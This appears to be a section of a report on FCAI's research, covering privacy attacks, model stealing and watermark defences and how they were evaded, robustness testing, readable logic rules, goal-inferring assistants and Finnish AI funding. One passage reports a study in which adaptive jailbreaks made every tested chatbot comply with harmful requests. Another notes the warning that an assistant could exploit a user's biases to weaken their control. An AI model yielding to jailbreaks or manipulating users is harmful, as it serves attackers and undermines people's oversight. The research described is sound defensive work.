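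Results on many image data sets followed the same kind of rule, as did those for a second attack, RMIA, which needs fewer imitation models. But the attacker's advantage against the single most exposed image fell more slowly than the average, and the researchers estimated that protecting such images without differential privacy would take an extremely large data set. A patient's unusual scan is likely to be among these highly exposed images. The rule may also fail for large networks trained from scratch, which can keep memorising individual examples however many they are trained on.

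Two of FCAI's objectives, learning from small datasets and protecting privacy, conflict. A model trained on data from only forty patients with a rare disease is the kind most likely to reveal information about them, and adding noise to protect their privacy reduces the model's accuracy most when the dataset is that small.

### Stealing a model through its answers

An attacker may want the model instead of the data. Many companies let customers query a model over the internet without letting them download it. A customer who sends enough inputs and records the answers can train a copy on them. This saves the cost of developing a model and lets the attacker practise other attacks on the copy. N. Asokan's group at Aalto published two early defences. Asokan is not on FCAI's early, incomplete list of professors in the privacy and security programme, so the work may belong more to the community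 around FCAI than to the centre itself.

*PRADA: Protecting against DNN Model Stealing Attacks* (Juuti, Szyller, Marchal and Asokan, 2018) describes a method for detecting model stealing from suspicious patterns in a customer's queries. For each new input, PRADA measures the distance to the most similar earlier input that received the same answer. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attacks at the time generated artificial inputs by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve and triggered an alarm. In the group's tests, PRADA detected every earlier attack with no false alarms.

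PRADA's perfect score covered only attacks that existed in 2018, and within two years the group found a way to evade it. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models: Real Threat or Boogeyman?* (2019), by Atli and colleagues, examined an attack that uses ordinary photographs instead of artificial inputs. The attack worked less well than its inventors' results suggested if, for example, the service returned only the top answer instead of a full list of probabilities. But the paper also concluded that a realistic attacker could copy complex models and evade the known defences.

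The group's other defence tries to make theft provable. In *DAWN: Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks* (2019), Szyller and colleagues had the service deliberately answer under 0.5 per cent of each customer's questions wrongly and keep a record of them. A copy trained on the answers would repeat most of these mistakes, while an independent model would repeat few, so the owner can test a suspect model with the recorded questions. DAWN marked every copy in the group's tests, with a chance of wrongful accusation below 1 in 2⁶⁴, and reduced accuracy by at most half a per cent.

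These results were hard to sustain against determined opponents. In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* (2021), Lukas and colleagues tested published watermarks against a wide range of removal methods and found that none was robust in practice. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Asokan and colleagues studied dishonest accusers. They searched for inputs that would make unrelated models give a chosen wrong answer, and presented those inputs as the "watermark". The false claims succeeded against common schemes, even when the accused model was Amazon's commercial image recognition service. DAWN's tiny error rate assumes an honest owner, so a court would need other evidence, such as a record of the watermark lodged with a third party before the dispute. Even that doesn't help if the accuser prepared the false evidence in advance.

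### Why robustness scores were too high

Adversarial examples are inputs altered on purpose to cause a model to make a mistake. For small colour photographs, researchers usually let an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people barely notice. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within that limit.

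Researchers cannot test every possible change to an image, so they run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Every attack misses some changes that would fool the model, so this count can only be too high. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack fools it on 250 of those. Its robust accuracy then appears to be 60 per cent. If a second attack fools it on 120 of the remaining 600, the figure drops to 48 per cent, and a third attack might lower it again.

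Some defences weakened the tests without making the model more robust. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the model's error fastest. If the gradient is almost zero, the attack has no direction to follow, though an image that fools the model may be very close by. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant can have this effect. The model's answers stay the same, but its confidence rises so close to 100 per cent that the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

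Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, then at the University of Tübingen, introduced a test called AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. Two of them follow the gradient and shorten their steps automatically when progress stalls, so a researcher can't weaken them by choosing a bad step size. One of these two also uses an error measure based on a ratio of the model's scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the measure. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The fourth alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient.

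Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points, and several defences failed altogether. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking that made results from different groups comparable.

Developers can design defences around a fixed test. RobustBench limits this by excluding several kinds of model that AutoAttack cannot test reliably, such as those that add randomness to their answers, and by accepting lower scores found with other attacks. Progress on the ranking has been slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent robust accuracy on the standard set of small photographs, when the best accuracy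 on unaltered images was near 100 per cent. They predicted that larger models and more data would not raise robust accuracy much beyond 90 per cent.

All of this work preceded Croce's move to Finland, as did a study closer to current safety concerns. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion got every chatbot they tested to comply with harmful requests by adapting the attack to each one. As with image models, a chatbot that resists a standard list of attacks may still fail against someone who studies it.

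At Aalto, Croce studies large models that handle both images and text, particularly their robustness and "alignment with human perception", according to HIIT's *ELLIS Institute Finland welcomes 9 new professors as principal investigators*. Alignment here means that the model treats two images as similar when people do. This matters for robustness because limiting changes to 8 steps per colour is only a crude way to ensure that an image looks the same to a person. Rotating a photograph slightly exceeds the limit, even though people can still easily tell what it shows.

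### Programs that a person can read

Andrew Cropper, who joined the University of Helsinki in the same round of recruitment, works on models that people can read. He uses inductive logic programming, which learns rules from examples and known facts. Cropper said in the University of Helsinki's *First group of principal investigators begin at ELLIS Institute Finland* that he aims to build systems that are "both powerful and understandable".

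Suppose a hospital wants a rule for when one drug makes another dangerous. It knows that drug a blocks enzyme e1, which breaks down drug b, and that drug c blocks enzyme e2, which breaks down drug d. Doctors have seen dangerous interactions between drugs a and b and between drugs c and d, but have given a with d and c with b without trouble. Popper, a system that Cropper and Rolf Morel described in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020), would propose rules and test them against these four cases.

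| Proposed rule: X clashes with Y if … | Result | What Popper rules out next |
|---|---|---|
| X blocks some enzyme, and some enzyme breaks down Y | Too general: it predicts that a clashes with d | Every rule that drops one of these conditions |
| X and Y block the same enzyme | Too specific: it misses both real clashes | Every rule that adds conditions to this one |
| X blocks an enzyme that breaks down Y | Correct in all four cases | Nothing, because the search is over |

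Popper would write the last rule as the one-line program `clash(X,Y) :- blocks(X,E), breaks_down(E,Y)`. A pharmacist can read it, see that it makes medical sense (the second drug builds up because the body can't break it down) and apply it to drugs that were not in the examples. The rule uses the same terms as the hospital's records, so nobody has to guess what an internal feature stands for, which was the difficulty with nonlinear independent component analysis.

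Each failure removes many candidates, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. With two relations and three variables, there are 18 possible conditions and 153 ways to choose two of them. With 20 relations and six variables, there are 720 conditions and about 1.6 trillion ways to choose five. Many of these are the same rule with the variables renamed, but even without the duplicates, there are far too many to test one by one.

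Cropper's later work raises this limit. In *Learning big logical rules by joining small rules* (2024), Hocquette and colleagues, including Matti Järvisalo of the University of Helsinki, learned rules with more than 100 conditions by finding and joining small pieces. This improves the search for rules, but a pharmacist can no longer check a rule that long at a glance.

Wrong labels cause another problem. If one doctor recorded a clash that never happened, there may be no sensible rule that fits every case. *Learning MDL logic programs from noisy data* (2024), by many of the same researchers, describes a method that minimises the length of the program plus its number of mistakes, so a short rule with two errors can score better than a long one with none. The researchers say the method copes with "moderate amounts of noise".

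The hardest limit is that somebody has to supply the facts before the search begins. A pharmacy database already lists which drugs block which enzymes, but an X-ray is millions of brightness values with no such relations marked. A neural network could extract them and pass them to the rule learner. Cropper wants Helsinki to lead in hybrid systems that combine logic with machine learning. A person could then read the final rule but would still have to trust the network to identify what is in the image, including when someone has altered the image to mislead it.

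## The second term, ELLIS Institute Finland and AI that infers what people want, 2022 to 2026

After the Academy of Finland renewed the flagship grant in January 2022, FCAI kept its research goals and added two tasks. One was to build virtual laboratories, which combine computer models of a scientific field with AI tools that help researchers decide what to try next. The other was to strengthen Finland's role in the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers. FCAI hosts the network's Finnish branch, ELLIS Unit Helsinki.

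A chemist using a virtual laboratory to look for a drug candidate weighs its strength against side effects, cost and difficulty of manufacture, but usually can't write that trade-off down as a formula. Better simulations don't solve this, because the software still needs a formula to optimise. Even Bayesian optimisation, which BOLFI uses to choose simulations, needs a score for each attempt. Kaski's group has tried to infer the formula from the choices people make as they work.

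### Advice instead of automation

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) proposed an assistant that makes suggestions during a task and learns what the person wants from how they respond. The person still takes every action. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has never seen this person work on this problem before.

To learn from a choice, the assistant needs a model of how people choose. In De Peuter and Kaski's model, the person picks the best action they can think of, with some chance of error, then compares it with the suggestion. The probability of switching to the suggestion is

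P(switch) = 1/(1 + e^(−βg))

where g is how much better the suggestion is by the person's own standards, and β is how reliably the person notices the difference. If β is 0, they switch half the time regardless. If β is very large, they almost always take the better option.

Suppose Liisa is planning a day out and is about to add a park, but the assistant suggests an art museum instead. The assistant's model starts with a probability of 0.5 that she cares most about art and 0.5 that she cares most about fresh air. The museum is worth 1 more than the park to an art lover and 1 less to a fresh-air lover. With β = 2, an art lover accepts the suggestion with probability 0.88 and a fresh-air lover with probability 0.12. When Liisa accepts, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she cares most about art from 0.5 to 0.88.

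But people also accept suggestions for reasons that have nothing to do with their goals. If, half the time, Liisa accepts whatever the assistant suggests out of habit, an art lover in her place would accept with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94, and someone who wants fresh air with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56. Her acceptance is then much weaker evidence of what she wants.

| How often Liisa accepts from habit | Chance of accepting if she wants art | Chance of accepting if she wants fresh air | Probability that she wants art, once she accepts |
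|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Half the time | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A refusal would still be strong evidence, because she never refuses out of habit. Even if she says yes out of habit half the time, turning down the museum would put the probability that she wants fresh air at 0.88.

An assistant that does not account for the habit becomes more overconfident with each acceptance. After three independent acceptances of this kind, it would put the probability that Liisa wants art above 99 per cent, when the correct figure is 83 per cent.

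De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers a person's biases along with their goal. It keeps a large collection of imaginary people, each with their own goal and biases. After each choice the real person makes, it gives more weight to the imaginary people who were likely to make the same choice. To plan its next suggestion, it repeatedly draws one of them and simulates the rest of the task. A suggestion can be worth making because it would improve the result, or because people with different goals or biases would respond to it differently, so the response would help identify the real person's.

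In the last row of the table, Liisa could accept a thousand suggestions without revealing anything. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that this is a general problem, because behaviour alone cannot always separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Someone who loves art and chooses well may behave exactly like someone who hates art and always chooses badly. The assistant therefore has to start with some assumptions about which biases are plausible.

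### Two tests on simulated people

In De Peuter and Kaski's first experiment, simulated people planned a day trip of up to 12 hours by choosing from 100 places to visit. Each person had their own interests among 20 topics and their own tolerance for admission prices. About half of them also had an anchoring bias, so they would not consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route. The researchers ran the experiment 75 times with new people and places.

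They compared the adviser with several assistants that took over. One watched the person for a while, inferred the goal and finished the trip alone. Another first asked the person to choose between pairs of trips. A third planned the trip itself but could hand a decision back to the person when it was unsure. The researchers measured the demands on the person by counting every action the person took and every question the person answered.

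From 18 interactions onward, advice led to better trips than any of these alternatives. It was slow at first because the plan started empty and only the person could add to it. A hybrid assistant, which could give advice or change the plan itself, did better than the alternatives from 8 interactions onward, but the person could not stop it if it made bad changes.

The second experiment simulated running a business with three products, much like a bakery. Unsold goods cost money to store, and customers who find the shelves empty may not come back. The simulated owners planned with a single guess of demand, which could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. In each of 20 runs, the owner made 50 production decisions.

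| Who makes the decisions | Mean total reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | 123.7 | 11.7 |
| Assistant, which can hand decisions back | 163.1 | 8.7 |
| Assistant, after watching ten decisions | 165.6 | 9.0 |
| Owner with advice, or the assistant directly | 175.0 | 8.3 |
| Owner with advice | 185.5 | 8.5 |
| Assistant that already knows the owner's goal | 187.6 | 7.6 |

Advice raised the owner's reward by half and came close to the result of an assistant that was given the goal from the start. In a case-by-case comparison, it did significantly better than every method that had to infer the goal. The standard errors look large next to some of the differences between methods, but the researchers could compare individual cases because they tested all the methods on the same 20 businesses.

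This complicates one of the paper's main claims, that advice combined with automation outperforms advice alone. The claim held for the day trips, but in the business it depended on how much work the owner was willing to do. With very little input from the owner, the best policy was to automate everything based on the prior. The hybrid was best from 19 owner actions to nearly 50, and advice alone was best when the owner made all 50 decisions.

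De Peuter and Kaski think the adviser did better mainly because a person can ignore a bad suggestion, whereas a bad change made by an automated assistant stays in the plan. The adviser also estimated the person's goal more accurately than the automated assistants did, but only slightly.

### How far this carries over to real people

The simulated people followed the same kind of choice model that the assistant used to interpret them, so the assistant had to infer only their goals and biases. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test errors in this model and that a perfect model of a person is unlikely. They did test narrower mistakes, and in the day trips, assistants that assumed either that everyone had the anchoring bias or that nobody did fell significantly behind after 11 interactions.

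Real choices violate the model in well-known ways. Under its basic rule, adding a third option can't change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Yet a traveller torn between a cheap hotel on the outskirts and an expensive one in the centre may lean towards the central one after seeing a third hotel that is equally expensive but less central. In a 2024 paper, De Peuter, Kaski and colleagues replaced the basic rule with an approximation of a model from cognitive science that allows for such effects. Fitted to large sets of human choices, it inferred people's preferences better than standard versions of the basic rule. This strengthens the part of the method that interprets choices, but doesn't show that a full assistant, giving advice over dozens of steps, would help a chemist.

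Another difficulty is that people's expectations of AI can affect their performance. In an experiment at Aalto, Agnes Kloft, Robin Welsch and colleagues asked participants to tell letters apart on a screen and said that an AI would adapt the display, for better or worse. According to FCAI's summary, people perform better if they think they have an AI assistant, even when they have been told that it is unreliable and won't help them. No AI was involved, so any benefit came from the participants' expectations, which the negative description did little to lower.

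A fair trial of a real assistant needs a third group with a sham assistant, much as a drug trial needs a placebo group. If researchers compared only people who have the assistant with people who have nothing, they would credit the software with gains that come from believing it helps. De Peuter and Kaski's comparisons avoid this problem because simulated people have no such expectations, but a trial with chemists would face it.

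The result also matters for safety, though less directly. De Peuter and Kaski call advice a promising solution to the value alignment problem (making an AI system pursue what people actually want) because the person keeps control and can reject harmful suggestions. This protection works only if people do reject them. If warning users that an AI is unreliable barely changes what they expect of it, a warning label may not make them check its advice either. The Aalto experiment measured performance on a simple task, not obedience to bad advice, so it doesn't establish this, but it does give a reason to test it.

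De Peuter and Kaski also argue that an adviser has to be understandable, since it must convince the person. Their experiments did not test this, because the assistant suggested single actions without giving reasons. An adviser could also convince people without being understandable. The researchers warn that an assistant with a very accurate model of a person could exploit that person's biases to weaken their control. Better user models make it easier both to help people and to manipulate them, and nothing in the method itself distinguishes the two.

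Kaski won €2.5 million from the European Research Council (ERC) in 2025 to continue in this direction. Tech.eu's *Finland's new AI powerhouse* (2025) describes the plan as two connected loops. In the outer loop, scientists design something, build it, test it and learn from the result, as they do now. In the inner loop, an expert and a simulation revise the design, and the model learns again from what the expert knows. The aim is to make models work outside the narrow conditions of their training data, where a chemist looking for a new kind of molecule needs them. Oulasvirta, of the interactive AI programme, also has a €2.5 million ERC grant to study user models.

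### A hundred doctoral students and a new institute

During its second term, FCAI also proposed a national doctoral programme in AI. The Ministry of Education allocated €25.5 million for 100 new posts at ten universities, according to Good News from Finland's *Ten Finnish universities join forces to educate in AI*. That is €255,000 a post. The programme was part of a three-year, €255 million trial of new ways to train doctoral researchers in many fields, so AI received a tenth of the total. FCAI reports that two calls in 2024 filled all 100 posts, in basic machine learning research and five areas of application. By the end of 2025, some of the students were nearly halfway to their degrees. The funding ends with the trial, and Finland will then need jobs for these researchers.

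ELLIS Institute Finland is meant to provide some of the senior posts. It recruits its own principal investigators, who lead research groups, whereas ELLIS units such as the one in Helsinki connect researchers who already have jobs. All 13 Finnish universities are partners. The institute had €6 million for its launch, and the Ministry of Education and Culture is providing €10 million a year from 2025 to 2028. The ministry's yearly funding is almost as much as the €11 million that the Academy reserved for FCAI's entire second term. A foundation set up by Peter Sarlin, the co-founder of the Helsinki company Silo AI, is adding €10 million for professorships.

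About 360 people applied in the first call, and the institute announced nine recruits, including Francesco Croce and Andrew Cropper, whose work on robustness and readable rules was covered in the previous section. It had ten recruits by the end of the year, according to FCAI (2025). The institute officially opened on Aalto's Otaniemi campus in November 2025, and a second call for principal investigators closed on 12 January 2026.

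Kaski directs both the institute and FCAI, and the institute's stated focus on AI for research and development and on teams of people and machines closely follows FCAI's second-term plans. This overlap makes cooperation easy but ties a large share of Finland's public money for AI research to one person's research agenda. The recruits reduce that risk somewhat, since Cropper's research on logic programs and Croce's on attacks against image models draw little on Kaski's work on inferring goals.

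Finland remains a small contributor to machine learning research. FCAI counted more than two dozen accepted submissions from all of Finland at NeurIPS 2025, the largest conference in the field, and its European offshoot. NeurIPS alone accepted more than 5,000 papers that year.

### Language models and the LUMI computers

Finland's best-known work on large language models took place mostly outside FCAI. TurkuNLP, a research group at the University of Turku, and Silo AI, which the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024, developed a model called Poro. They trained its 34 billion adjustable weights on Finnish, English and computer code. There is far too little Finnish text to train a model of that size on Finnish alone, and the developers found that adding English improved the model's Finnish. FCAI deals with scarce data differently, by stating prior knowledge in a probabilistic model.

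They trained Poro on LUMI, a European supercomputer in the northern town of Kajaani. Its successor, LUMI-AI, will cost €388 million, well above FCAI's announced eight-year budget. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and six countries are sharing the cost, and the French state-owned company Bull will build the machine with AMD chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). LUMI-AI will have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI but less than twice the capacity for conventional computing, according to Yli-Korhonen (2026, *Kajaaniin nousee lähes 400 miljoonan euron LUMI-AI-supertietokone*). A training and networking centre for LUMI-AI's users shares premises with ELLIS Institute Finland.

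### FCAI-X

FCAI's flagship funding was due to end in 2026, so its researchers had to compete for more. The Research Council of Finland, formerly the Academy of Finland, opened a new call to both outgoing flagships and newcomers, and wanted them to have an equal chance (Research Council of Finland, *New RCF call for applications for Finnish Flagships being prepared for 2026*, 2025). The call drew 36 applications (Research Council of Finland, *36 applications submitted to fifth Finnish Flagship call*, 2026), and six won funding.

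The Research Council of Finland announced the winners in November 2026 (Suomen Akatemia, 2026). The six topics are expertise in AI, inequality, global health threats, emotions, a fair transition to hydrogen, and the combination of intelligence and communication networks. Aalto will coordinate the AI flagship, FCAI-X, which will develop new AI methods (Aalto-yliopisto, *Aalto koordinoi tekoälyn tutkimuksen lippulaivaa ja on mukana neljässä muussa hankkeessa*, 2026). The University of Turku, home of TurkuNLP, is a partner.

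The Council reserved €60 million for the six flagships' first term, from January 2027 to April 2031, an average of €10 million each. The University of Turku reports over €11 million for the inequality flagship and over €7.8 million for the one on emotions. This leaves about €41 million for the other four, including FCAI-X, so the new AI flagship's grant is probably similar to FCAI's last one. The Research Council of Finland's *2026 Finnish Flagship Programme 5* limits the grant to 70 per cent of the costs. If FCAI-X received €10 million, the host organisations would have to add at least €4.3 million.

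FCAI's win was also a judgement on its record, since the call asked for evidence of past results and impact. Individual experts, mostly from abroad, first reviewed the applications, and a panel then ranked those it had given one of the two highest ratings. This process compared applications with one another, so the win doesn't establish what FCAI achieved with its earlier grants or what would have happened without them.

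The 2022 review came closer to evaluating results, but it praised six flagships as a group, and the Academy of Finland's announcement did not assess FCAI separately. The panel relied on interviews, a survey of stakeholders, and the flagships' own applications and progress reports. FCAI-X will have its own interim evaluation before the Council decides on a second term, from 2031 to 2034. The Council plans to give the six flagships another €60 million for that term.
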